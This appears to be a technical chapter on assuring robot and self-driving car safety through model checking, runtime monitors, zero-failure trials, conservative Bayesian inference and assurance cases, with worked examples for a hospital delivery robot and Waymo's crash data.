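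Formulas, like software, can have bugs. One published formula, `P>=1 [F (rad=1 & sw=1)]`, is described as meaning that warning-level radiation always triggers Caution mode. It actually means that every mission is certain to have warning-level radiation and Caution mode at the same time at some point. This is false for the many missions that encounter no such radiation, even if the wrapper works perfectly.

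In the published model, the expected number of moves is infinite because a robot in Emergency Retrieval stays at its waypoint forever and never reaches any of the three endings. Counting a halt as a fourth ending would fix this.

A plugin turns PRISM's results into part of an assurance case, a structured argument that the robot is safe. The team also compares the approach with principles from three nuclear regulators.

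### A safety wrapper for the hospital robot

The same method works for the hospital robot. Suppose its navigation software has a 0.001 chance of a hazardous error on each of a mission's four legs. Without a wrapper,

P(hazardous failure) = 1 − 0.999⁴ ≈ 0.0040

That is 4 hazardous failures per 1,000 missions, and the target allows 1.

The supplier therefore adds a wrapper that stops the robot when someone is too close. In the Markov chain, the robot completes each leg without an error with probability 0.999. If there is an error, the wrapper catches it with probability *c* and the mission ends in a safe stop. Otherwise it ends in a hazardous failure. The formula becomes

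P(hazardous failure) = (1 − *c*) × (1 − 0.999⁴)

| Share of errors the wrapper stops | Hazardous failures per mission | Meets the target of 0.001? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no wrapper) | 0.0040 | No |
| 70% | 0.0012 | No |
| 75% | 0.0010 | Barely |
| 90% | 0.0004 | Yes |

Solving for *c* gives about 75%, so for the robot to meet its target, the wrapper must stop at least that share of hazardous navigation errors. This requirement on one component is much easier to test than the target for the whole robot, because testers can provoke errors and count how many the wrapper stops, instead of waiting for failures that occur a few times in 1,000 missions.

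The supplier can also use the formula to compare improvements. Halving the navigation error rate would lower the failure probability only to 0.0020 without a wrapper, but it would reduce the requirement on the wrapper to 50%.

The 75% figure depends on the wrapper stopping every kind of error equally well. Suppose half the errors occur because the camera does not detect a person, and the wrapper uses the same camera. The wrapper might stop none of these errors and 90% of the others, which is 45% overall. The failure probability would then be 0.0022, more than twice the limit. Giving the wrapper a separate distance sensor could help more than improving its software.

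A wrapper can also make the robot less reliable. If it stops the robot for no reason on 1 leg in 200, only about 97.6% of missions finish without a stop. The hospital's threshold for punctual deliveries is 98%, so a robot that calls a technician after every stop would miss that threshold even if nothing else delayed it.

### Generating evidence for robot software

Writing these formulas takes expertise that most robot developers lack. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, replace most of this work with templates. An engineer fills in a sentence such as "When [event] occurs, [event] shall also be seen". Software turns it into a formula, and once a suitable tool has checked the formula against a RoboChart model, it attaches the result to the safety argument. The team tried this on four robots:

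| Robot | Example of a requirement | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Mail delivery robot | The probability of running out of power is below 0.5 at each office | PRISM |
| Painting robot | The high-voltage setting goes to zero when the 24-volt supply is off | FDR |
| Underwater vehicle | The software that enforces its safety limits never deadlocks | Isabelle |
| Robot that unscrews laptop screens | A component always responds when another requests an image | FDR |

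The theorem prover Isabelle works by logical deduction instead of visiting states one by one. Yan and colleagues needed it for the underwater vehicle because the model contains real numbers, which FDR cannot handle.

The mail robot shows how quickly models grow. Its diagrams have 8 states, but PRISM had to handle 643,972 once it combined them with the robot's position, battery level and other variables. Each check took about 40 seconds on a modest computer, and the robot met the power requirement at all eight offices. However, the requirement is weak, because a robot that ran out of power on every mission could still pass, provided it did so in different places.

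For models that already had formulas handwritten by experts, the generated formulas gave the same verdicts. It is less clear that the method saves time, since filling in a template takes 5 to 10 minutes per requirement, while writing the formula by hand takes 3 to 10 minutes and updating the argument another 1 or 2. The method probably helps most when a team has no CSP expert or has to repeat the checks after every design change. Yan and colleagues note that their models were small and that they have not yet tried the method at industrial scale.

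### The model and the robot

The main objection to this approach is that a proof covers the model, not the robot. If the hospital robot's true error rate is 0.002 per leg instead of the modelled 0.001, the wrapper has to stop 87% of errors instead of 75%, and model checking will not reveal the mistake. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko et al., 2026) describes the need for a model as the key bottleneck of formal methods. Experts who build models by hand overlook things, and models learned from data contain statistical noise.

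A model can also differ from the design it represents. The wrapper is supposed to halt the nuclear robot immediately after a critical reading. But in the published PRISM model, the navigator and the wrapper take separate steps, and PRISM picks at random among the available steps, so the modelled robot can keep driving before the wrapper reacts. Here the model behaves worse than the design, which is a safer error than behaving better.

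*Checking the assumptions in operation.* Software can compare the robot with its model while the robot works. *Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) does this with the CSP model of a rover that inspects a simulated nuclear store. The runtime monitor rejects any event the model does not allow, such as driving to another waypoint after a red radiation reading. After a red reading, every path in the model leads to an aborted mission, so the monitor can also report, two events before the abort, that the mission will not succeed. In a normal mission, it confirmed eight events before the end that the rover would visit every waypoint.

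These predictions assume that the rover follows the model, so they can't account for a broken wheel. Monitoring took about 2 milliseconds per event for the rover but about 0.7 seconds for an artificial model with 200 densely connected states, which would be too slow for emergency braking.

Checking only for events that the model treats as impossible cannot reveal wrong probabilities, because a hazardous error is possible in the model whether its rate is 0.001 or 0.002. Kurečka and colleagues use a monitor that bets against the model to detect wrong probabilities. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each observation at odds that cannot make a profit on average if the model is right. If it raises an alarm only when the stake reaches 20, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the robot runs.

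In one example, the model gives a simulated robot a 65 to 85% chance of reaching the square it aims for. Each bet multiplies the monitor's stake by 1.1 if the robot gets there and by 0.4 if it slips. Even at 85%, the average multiplier is 0.995, so the stake shrinks on average. If wind raises the true probability to 95%, the average multiplier is 1.065, and the stake typically grows to 20 times its starting value after roughly 70 moves.

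A wrong estimate of a rare event's rate takes much longer to detect. Even the best bet would need an average of about 7,700 legs, or more than 1,900 missions, to detect that the hospital robot's error rate is 0.002 and not 0.001. By then the robot would have made about 15 hazardous errors, which the wrapper would have had to deal with.

The monitor is also software and can have faults. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) presents a monitor for robots that work alongside people, written in Lean 4, a language for both programs and proofs. The proofs apply to the program itself, so there is no separate implementation that might differ from the verified version. Its developers have not yet connected it to a physical robot or live sensors. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) finds that runtime monitoring works on larger systems than verification before deployment but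 gives weaker guarantees.

*Measuring the parameters.* Engineers can replace assumed probabilities with measured ones. A common method, which Gerasimou and Zhao (2026), in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*, describe, takes a weighted average of a prior guess and the observed frequency. The weights are the number of observations the guess is worth and the number actually made. If the hospital's guess of 0.001 is worth 1,000 legs, and the robot then makes 8 errors in 4,000 legs, the new estimate is

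(1,000 × 0.001 + 8) ÷ (1,000 + 4,000) = 0.0018

The wrapper now has to stop about 86% of errors.

Experts often cannot estimate the probability of a single transition, such as a fruit-picking robot failing to grasp a fruit. They are more likely to know, for example, that 80% of the last 200 missions succeeded and that the average mission took 4.75 seconds. Gerasimou and Zhao's tool, EPIK, searches for transition probabilities that fit such facts and uses them to calculate quantities nobody has recorded, such as energy use. Different sets of probabilities can fit the same facts, so a set that fits well may still contain wrong probabilities.

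A large neural network has too many possible behaviours for engineers to check them all. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends the Simplex architecture, in which the network controls the robot only while a monitor detects that certain safety conditions hold. If the conditions stop holding, a simpler controller takes over and, for example, brakes. Engineers need to verify the simple controller but not the network. The safety wrappers in the nuclear and hospital robots follow the same principle.

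Another approach is to replace the network with a simpler model for the proof. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) approximates learned behaviour with decision trees and translates these into a Markov chain for PRISM. The safety estimates were within 0.5 percentage points of the original network's behaviour. That is a close match, but an error of 0.5 percentage points is 5 missions in 1,000, five times the hospital robot's allowance.

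### What remains unproved for learned perception

A Simplex monitor still needs accurate information about the robot's surroundings. Zheng and colleagues point out that if the perception software omits a pedestrian, all later reasoning can be formally correct but based on a false description of the world. Proving that a camera system will not make this error is hard, because nobody can list all the images it might capture in a hospital corridor.

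One way around the problem is to count the mistakes a neural network makes. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) tested a network that guides a taxiing aircraft on 11,108 samples and recorded how often it confused each true state with each other state. It then used these frequencies as probabilities in a model of the whole system. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) refines the method by using a separate set of probabilities for each environmental condition.

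A Markov chain with fixed probabilities of this kind samples perception errors independently at each step, so it can greatly underestimate the chance of repeated errors. If a detector misses a person in 10% of images, the chain gives a probability of 0.1% that the detector misses them three times in a row. But if the cause is a laundry trolley that hides the person's legs, the detector may well miss them in all three images, and the true probability could be close to 10%.

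*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) uses a limit on the size of the error instead. In the simplest version of the method, an engineer measures 99 errors and sorts them by size. There is then at least a 95% chance that the next error will be no larger than the 95th smallest, provided it comes from the same conditions. The full method covers whole journeys and sets different limits for different situations because, for example, a camera's images may blur at high speed. It then calculates every position the vehicle could reach with errors up to those limits and checks that none is unsafe. Geng and colleagues tested the method on a simple simulated car and on a model of a racing car at one-tenth scale.

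Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, go further and include the images in the proof. They train a small network to generate what the camera would see in each state, under a range of physical conditions such as lighting, and verify the controller on every image this network can generate. On an emergency-braking problem with colour images, for which nobody had previously reported results, they either proved the car safe or found a failure for over 80% of the starting conditions, and got no verdict for the rest. They trained the image generator on simulated pictures, so applying the results to a real car would require evidence that both the simulator and the generator are faithful. They describe the verification of vision-based systems as a largely open problem.

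These methods could support the claim that the hospital robot will stop in time as long as its perception errors stay within certain limits. They cannot prove that the errors will stay within those limits for a patient lying on the floor under a blanket if the data included no such patient. The hospital has to test the robot and run it on trial to find out how often it meets such cases and how often it misses them.

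## Estimating failure rates from tests and trial operation

A good delivery robot has so few hazardous failures that most trials end without one. The hospital then has to decide how much evidence of safety such a trial provides. Classical statistical methods use only the trial data, while Bayesian methods also use what the assessor knew about the robot beforehand.

### Missions without a failure

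Suppose the robot's true failure rate is exactly at the limit, 1 hazardous failure per 1,000 missions. It completes one mission safely with probability 0.999, and *n* missions in a row with probability 0.999ⁿ. The hospital wants a trial so long that a robot this bad, or worse, has at most a 5% chance of finishing it without a hazardous failure:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2

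The trial therefore needs 2,995 missions without a failure, which would take 75 days at 40 deliveries a day. For any low failure rate, dividing 3 by the rate gives almost the same answer, because ln(0.05) is about −3.

Statisticians call this 95% confidence, meaning that an unacceptable robot would fail the test at least 95% of the time. This does not mean that a robot that passes has a 95% probability of meeting the target. If a supplier made only unacceptable robots, a few would pass by luck, and none of those would meet the target.

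Many good robots would also fail the test. A robot with half the permitted failure rate has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 missions without a hazardous failure. The hospital could allow one failure in a longer trial of about 4,740 missions, which would raise that robot's chance of passing to 31%. The hospital has to choose the rule before the trial starts, because extending a trial after a failure gives bad robots another chance to pass.

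### Success rates

Late deliveries are much more common than injuries, so a short trial gives more information about punctuality than about safety. Suppose 45 of 50 trial deliveries arrive on time. The observed success rate is 90%, but the 95% Clopper–Pearson confidence interval runs from about 78% to 97%. The lower limit is the success rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of 45 or more on-time deliveries, and the upper limit is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of 45 or fewer.

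The hospital requires 98%, so this robot very probably falls short. But even 50 punctual deliveries out of 50 would not show that a robot meets the threshold, because the interval would start at about 93%. The hospital would need 149 punctual deliveries in a row to show this, by the same calculation as for hazardous failures.

Researchers who train robots have often relied on much less evidence. A *policy* is the program, usually a neural network, that chooses a robot's movements. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) surveyed 13 recent papers on policies that follow written instructions and found that 10 to 20 trials per condition was typical. None of the papers reported confidence intervals. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) does report them, and they show how little 10 trials can establish. The confidence interval for the success rate is 72 to 100% when all 10 trials succeed and 49 to 94% when 8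 do.

Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many trials. The simulation benchmark *RoboLab* (2026) ran 10 trials per task and treats single-task results as coarse indicators. It recommends at least 100, which would give a margin of about 10 percentage points for a policy that succeeds half the time. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives the same figure for real robots. It adds that support for a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on the number of objects tested, so 100 attempts to pick up the same two cups provide little evidence about a third.

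Comparing two policies takes even more trials. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a result of 60% against 70% over 20 trials may be noise. Arkhangelskiy estimates that reliably detecting a difference of 5 percentage points takes 600 to 1,500 pairs of trials. He names *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) as the most rigorous evaluation so far. It used 50 to 200 trials per condition and compared policies in the same session, and the operators did not know which policy was running.

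Researchers can reduce these numbers in several ways:

- **Recording more than success or failure.** Arkhangelskiy timed how long four policies took to move objects between bins. Comparing the full range of times revealed two differences within 30 trials per object that success rates had missed. The two best policies remained indistinguishable, and the best took about seven times as long per object as a person operating the same robot.
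- **Stopping early.** Someone who checks the results after every trial and stops when one policy is ahead will often pick a winner by luck. Sequential tests correct for this. *Physical AI* describes one that needs up to 32% fewer trials, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to other measurements.
- **Adding simulated trials.** *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real trials with many simulated ones. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a method of this kind saves up to a quarter of the real trials if simulated and real results agree closely, and none if they are unrelated.

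A hundred trials are enough to estimate a success rate roughly, but not to support a safety claim. A policy with no hazardous failures in 100 trials could still have a hazardous failure rate of almost 3 in 100, nearly 30 times the hospital's limit.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The classical calculation ignores everything the hospital knew before the trial, including any proofs about the safety wrapper. Bayesian inference can use this knowledge, but it requires a complete prior, with a probability for every range of failure rates, which few assessors could defend. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) argues that assessors who choose a convenient mathematical curve for the prior add assumptions they cannot justify. These assumptions can determine the result when the trial has few or no failures.

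Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires only a partial prior. For the hospital robot it works as follows:

1. The assessor states a belief they can defend, such as being 80% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. This is the engineering goal, which is stricter than the target of 1 in 1,000.
2. Infinitely many priors fit this belief, because it leaves open how the 80% is spread below 1 in 10,000 and how the other 20% is spread above it.
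3. Each of these priors would give some posterior confidence that the robot meets its target. CBI finds the lowest.

The prior that gives the lowest result after a clean trial has only two possible failure rates. It puts the whole 80% at exactly 1 in 10,000, because a robot with that rate is the least likely of those that meet the goal to complete the trial cleanly. It puts the other 20% just above 1 in 1,000, because a robot with that rate is the most likely of those that miss the target to complete the trial cleanly. None of the 20% goes between the two rates, where the robot would miss the goal but meet the target, because the assessor has no evidence for putting it there.

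Let θ be the prior confidence in the goal, ε the goal, *p* the target and *n* the number of clean missions. Bayes' rule then gives

lowest posterior confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

The calculation is easier in odds. An assessor who is 80% sure starts with odds of 4 to 1, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1, so the trial has to multiply the odds by 4.75. Each clean mission multiplies them by 0.9999 ÷ 0.999, or about 1.0009, so reaching 4.75 takes 1,731 clean missions.

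| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean missions needed for 95% confidence in the target |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

CBI needs fewer missions than the classical 2,995 only if the assessor starts out more than about 56% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The last row follows from the definitions, because an assessor who is already 95% sure of that limit is at least as sure that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. In that case the release decision depends entirely on the prior.

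The result also depends on the goal. If the assessor were 80% sure only that the failure rate is at most 1 in 2,000, the robot would need 3,114 clean missions. No number of clean missions would support a claim stricter than the goal, because the worst prior gives no probability to failure rates below the goal.

In the earlier example with two possible failure rates, an assessor who started at 50% needed only 653 clean missions because they assumed that a faulty robot would fail 5 times per 1,000 missions, which is easy to detect. CBI allows for a robot that only just misses the target.

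*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) calculated a similar case for vehicles with less demanding targets, such as those that inspect offshore rigs. Fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles were needed with 90% prior confidence and the same goal and target, counted per mile. The classical method needed two to three times as many.

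The two-point prior shows how low the confidence could be without contradicting the assessor's stated belief. Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that this prior is not what the assessor believes. Nobody thinks that only two failure rates are possible. It is the worst prior only for this claim. An assessor who wanted the probability that the next 1,000 missions will all be safe would have to find the worst prior for that question, since reusing this one could give an overconfident answer.

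### What could justify the prior

Using 90% instead of 80% shortens the trial by 901 missions, more than three weeks of deliveries, so a supplier has a reason to prefer the higher figure. The assessor should choose the figure before the trial and record the evidence for it.

Some of the evidence can come from the design. If the hospital robot has a 0.001 chance of a hazardous navigation error per leg, its safety wrapper has to stop about 97.5% of these errors to bring the rate down to 1 in 10,000. Testers could provoke errors, and 119 successful stops in a row would support the 97.5% figure at 95% classical confidence. However, the provoked errors would have to resemble those the robot makes in the corridors, and the 0.001 estimate also needs evidence to support it.

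Zhao and colleagues also suggest checking what share of similar systems, verified equally well, turned out to be as safe as intended. If 8 of the supplier's last 10 robots met their goals, the estimate is 80%, with an interval from 49 to 94%. The number of missions required falls from 3,270 at 50% to 830 at 90%, so this record alone is not enough to decide how long the trial should be.

Experts can also estimate the probability directly. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, recommend formal procedures for this, which make the reasoning visible and reduce bias. They cite a US assessment of nuclear risks that obtained probabilities this way where data were scarce. If several values are defensible, the assessor should repeat the calculation with each. The cautious choice for the hospital is the trial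 length calculated from the lowest defensible value.

### After a failure

When a failure occurs, the assessor also needs a belief about the lowest failure rate the robot could have. This rate is above zero because, for example, a wheel could break even if the software were perfect. Suppose the assessor is sure that the hospital robot's rate is at least 1 in a million. The robot completes 1,731 missions without failure, which brings the confidence to 95%, and then has a hazardous failure on the next mission. The lowest confidence drops to about 2%, and the robot needs a total of about 8,470 missions, with no further failures, to return to 95%.

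The drop is so large because a failure changes which prior is the worst. The worst prior now puts the 80% on a failure rate of one in a million missions, and a robot that reliable is very unlikely to have failed in the trial. If the assessor had allowed a failure rate of zero, the worst prior would put the 80% on that rate. A single failure would then rule it out, and the lowest confidence would be zero.

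Salako and Muhammad (2026) show that something similar can happen when a system fails in two ways. They consider a self-driving car's monitor, which decides whether to allow a planned movement or intervene. It can intervene when it should not (a false positive) or fail to intervene when it should (a false negative). The assessor is sure the total failure rate is above some tiny minimum, but has no evidence about the minimum for each type of failure.

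That assessor cannot rule out a good monitor whose rare failures are all false negatives. If the log records one false positive, the worst prior puts all the confidence in the development target on this monitor, which could not have produced the failure. The confidence then falls to zero, and later successes cannot restore it, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, which leaves zero at zero.

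If the log records only "failure" without the type, the possibility that the monitor is good keeps some of its probability, because a good monitor could also have produced a failure of some kind. Confidence can then recover, and the assessor ends up more confident because the log omitted a detail. CBI does not prevent this, because it finds the lowest confidence for the data and statistical model it is given, and omitting the failure types changes the model.

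Knowing the type would not always reduce confidence to zero. An assessor who could justify a minimum rate for each type could regain confidence after a failure, though sometimes very slowly. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. Regaining 95% confidence takes about 10 trillion more correct decisions, roughly a thousand times as many as in the calculation without types.

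If the log doesn't record whether each failure of the monitor was a false positive or a false negative, an assessor can calculate the confidence for every possible combination and report the lowest. For two failures, the combinations are two false positives, two false negatives, or one of each. If the monitor has not failed, the missing detail makes no difference.

A result of zero shows that the assessor's stated beliefs are too weak to support the claim given what happened, not that the monitor is bad. The remedy is better evidence about each type of failure rather than a longer trial.

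The hospital should therefore log when its safety wrapper stops unnecessarily or fails to stop for a person. Unnecessary stops are hard to identify because a safe outcome after braking does not show whether braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad suggest using the sensor data recorded just before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it. They acknowledge that such reconstructions can be wrong and that their calculations do not account for this.

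### Self-driving cars and rare deaths

Self-driving cars provide the largest public record for these methods. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the zero-failure calculation to road deaths. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that they do no worse, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

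Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Injuries are much more common, so the calculation for reported injuries gives only about 4 million miles.

With CBI, Zhao and colleagues reduced the 275 million miles to 69 million for an assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers. For an assessor who is only 10% sure, the figure rises to 476 million.

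The fleets have since grown far beyond what RAND assumed. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives Waymo's total through December 2025 as 170.7 million, so the fleet drove about 100 million miles in six months. But these miles came from a commercial service after release, so RAND's point about testing before release still holds.

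Waymo compares its crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row corresponds to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Even if the human figure were exact, a count of 3 would be consistent with a true reduction of between about 85% and 99%. This is still strong evidence that serious crashes are rarer with Waymo than with human drivers on those roads.

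Waymo's record is much weaker evidence about deaths, because its category combines them with serious injuries. Cars as dangerous as the average human driver in 2013 would cause about 3 deaths over 271.3 million miles, and would have about a 5% chance of causing none. So even with no deaths, 271.3 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million that RAND's standard requires. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars have half the human death rate would take 550 million miles without a death.

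These figures also depend on which human drivers are used for comparison. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the US rate has been between about 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, so the zero-death requirement ranges from 214 to 272 million miles. These rates are national averages that include motorways and country roads, whereas the human rates in Waymo's comparison come from city streets. Waymo advises against comparing its cars with a national average.

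*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that crashes per mile can be compared with human figures only if those figures come from matching places and conditions. Waymo adjusts its human figures for where its cars drive but not for the time of day. It also corrects for injury crashes that people never report to the police, but makes no such correction in the other two rows of the table, so those rows probably make human drivers look safer than they are. Analysts have raised another limitation, that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

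Human drivers include people who are drunk or driving old cars, which affects comparisons with autonomous cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles that partly addresses this. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, so newer safety equipment explains little of the difference.

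The reduction varies by type of crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that an earlier study of 56.7 million miles of driving found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. In Waymo's latest figures, injury crashes of this type are 96% below the human rate, but rear-end injury crashes are only 48% below it. The counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault, which even a better robot cannot always avoid.

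### When the assumptions fail

All these calculations assume that trials are independent, that they match real use and that the robot stays the same. In practice, each assumption often fails.

*Independent trials.* Missions run under the same conditions may not be independent. A trolley that blocks a corridor all morning may cause ten failures, and ten successes in an empty corridor may provide little more evidence than one. If the hospital runs 50 deliveries in five sessions of ten, and results within a session have a correlation of 0.2, the 50 deliveries estimate the success rate about as precisely as 18 independent ones would. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark in which each job starts from whatever state the last one left, recommends treating the whole run as the unit of analysis or accounting for the dependence between jobs.

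Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended CBI to assessors who are not sure that trials are independent. They found that a long clean record can eventually lower confidence. Applied to the hospital robot, with 80% prior confidence in the goal and a 1% prior probability that failures tend to cluster, their method gives these results:

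| Clean missions | Lowest confidence, sure of independence | Lowest confidence, 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1,731 | 95% | 94% |
| 5,000 | 99.7% | 98% |
| 20,000 | Over 99.9% | 92% |
| 50,000 | Over 99.9% | 35% |

In the worst case of clustering, every mission has the same outcome as the one before, so 50,000 missions without a recorded failure count as one. If outcomes were independent, a robot that fails once in 10,000 missions would almost certainly have failed at least once in 50,000. The record therefore starts to suggest that the missions were all alike, for example because every one was unusually easy or because nobody noticed the failures.

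The 1% doubt has a small effect here, as the robot needs about 2,060 missions instead of 1,731 to reach 95%. But such doubt can matter far more for stricter claims. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, software passes 100,000 tests without a failure. An assessor who assumes independence can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below 4.7 in 100,000. If the assessor instead gives a prior probability of only 0.35% to failures clustering, the 99% confidence limit rises to 1 in 10.

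To remove this doubt, the hospital has to show that the missions differed, for example by spreading them over several weeks, wards and robots, and that staff would have noticed a failure. Continuing the same trial is not enough. An isolated failure can help, because it shows that the outcomes are not all the same, but the robot then needs many more missions without a failure.

*Conditions that match real use.* Each condition has to occur as often in testing as it does in operation. The hospital robot has 0.5 hazardous failures per 1,000 missions in quiet corridors alone, but 2.25 when half its deliveries are during visiting hours, so it misses its target. If the hospital tests it only in quiet corridors, the robot has a 42% chance of completing 1,731 missions without a hazardous failure. With the real mix of conditions, the chance is 2%.

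Unusually difficult tests help engineers find faults, but they overstate the failure rate in normal use unless the assessor adjusts for how often each difficulty occurs there. Unrecorded failures make the estimate too low. If staff notice only half the robot's hazardous failures, the classical trial must be twice as long, at 5,990 missions.

Estimating a failure rate from past operation assumes that the robot stays the same. An update can change the rate, so the safest course is to restart the count after each one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a constant rate may still be a reasonable approximation if a simple safety system prevents most accidents and only the learning software changes. Even then, new software can make new kinds of errors that the safety system was not built to stop.

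Waymo's 271.3 million miles have the same problem, since they accumulated over years in which its software changed. They are better evidence about the service as a whole than about the version now on the road. At 40 deliveries a day, the hospital robot completes about 1,200 missions a month. If the supplier updates it monthly, no version will reach 1,731 missions unless the hospital can justify counting some completed by earlier versions.

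## Building an assurance case and putting a number on confidence

The hospital now has a model-checking result for the safety wrapper, some test results and the opinions of people who know the wards. None of these alone shows that the robot will have at most 1 hazardous failure per 1,000 missions. An *assurance case* is a structured argument that connects such evidence to a claim about a system in a stated setting, so that a certifier can check each part.

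The argument starts from a *top claim* that the supplier wants others to accept. Engineers divide it into sub-claims until evidence can support each one directly, and usually draw the result as a tree. The most familiar notation is Goal Structuring Notation, which Yan and colleagues use for their robots. It has symbols for claims ("goals"), evidence ("solutions"), context, assumptions, justifications and the reasoning that divides one claim into several.

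Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, describe a strict version of the method called Assurance 2.0. In this version, if all the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be true. If they only make it likely, either the reasoning is wrong or a sub-claim is missing. Each step can also have a *side-claim* stating the conditions under which the reasoning is valid. For example, an argument that deals with hazards one at a time needs a side-claim that the list of hazards is complete.

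### A small case for the hospital robot

The top claim is that the robot has at most 1 hazardous failure per 1,000 missions on its current routes and with its current software.

| Part | Statement | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-claim 1 | The wrapper stops the robot whenever the distance sensor reports a person too close | Proof: a model checker searched every state of the wrapper's design |
| Sub-claim 2 | The sensor reports the person in time after at least 75% of hazardous navigation errors | Test: testers provoked 100 errors, and the robot stopped in time after 95 |
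| Sub-claim 3 | The robot can injure someone only through a navigation error | Expert judgment: nurses, technicians and a safety engineer reviewed the possible hazards |
| Assumption | The navigation software makes a hazardous error on at most 1 leg in 1,000 | The supplier's estimate, not yet tested |

If all four statements are true, the top claim follows from the formula used at the design stage. Four legs give about 4 hazardous errors per 1,000 missions, and the wrapper lets through at most a quarter of them.

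Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish what evidence measures from what it is useful for. The test measured 95 stops after 100 provoked errors. The useful claim is that the sensor will do well enough in the hospital, which follows only if the provoked errors resemble real ones. An assessor who looks only at the test report could easily miss the inference from one to the other.

A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a report that the robot's lid trapped a nurse's hand, which contradicts sub-claim 3. An undercutting defeater only removes a reason to believe the claim. If everyone in the sensor test was standing, the sensor may still detect a patient lying on the floor, but the test is not evidence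 that it does.

Someone then has to investigate each defeater. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett et al., 2025) treats a claim as false if an exact defeater, one that directly negates it, survives the investigation, and as unsupported if a more exploratory doubt survives. The hospital could repair its case by adding a sub-claim about the lid and repeating the sensor test with people sitting and lying down.

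Some doubts about an assurance case will remain. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) accepts them only if the risk they pose is negligible, or if they are minor and few. For example, ten unresolved warnings from a code-checking program might be acceptable where a hundred would not.

### Why the three kinds of evidence cannot be averaged

Suppose an assessor accepts the assumption about navigation errors and is 99% confident in sub-claim 1, 99% in sub-claim 2 and 90% in sub-claim 3. The argument works only if all three are true, and the probability of that is at most 90%, or about 88% if the three doubts are independent. Averaging the three figures would give 96%, which would wrongly satisfy the hospital's 95% rule. The robot might meet its target even if a sub-claim is false, but this argument would then give no reason to believe that it does.

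The percentages also describe different kinds of doubt. For the proof, the remaining 1% is doubt about whether the design matches the installed software, whether the engineers checked the right property, and whether the tool works. Bloomfield and Rushby quote the computer scientist Cliff Jones's point that a proof can show only that a program meets its formal specification, and that no mathematics can show that the specification is useful.

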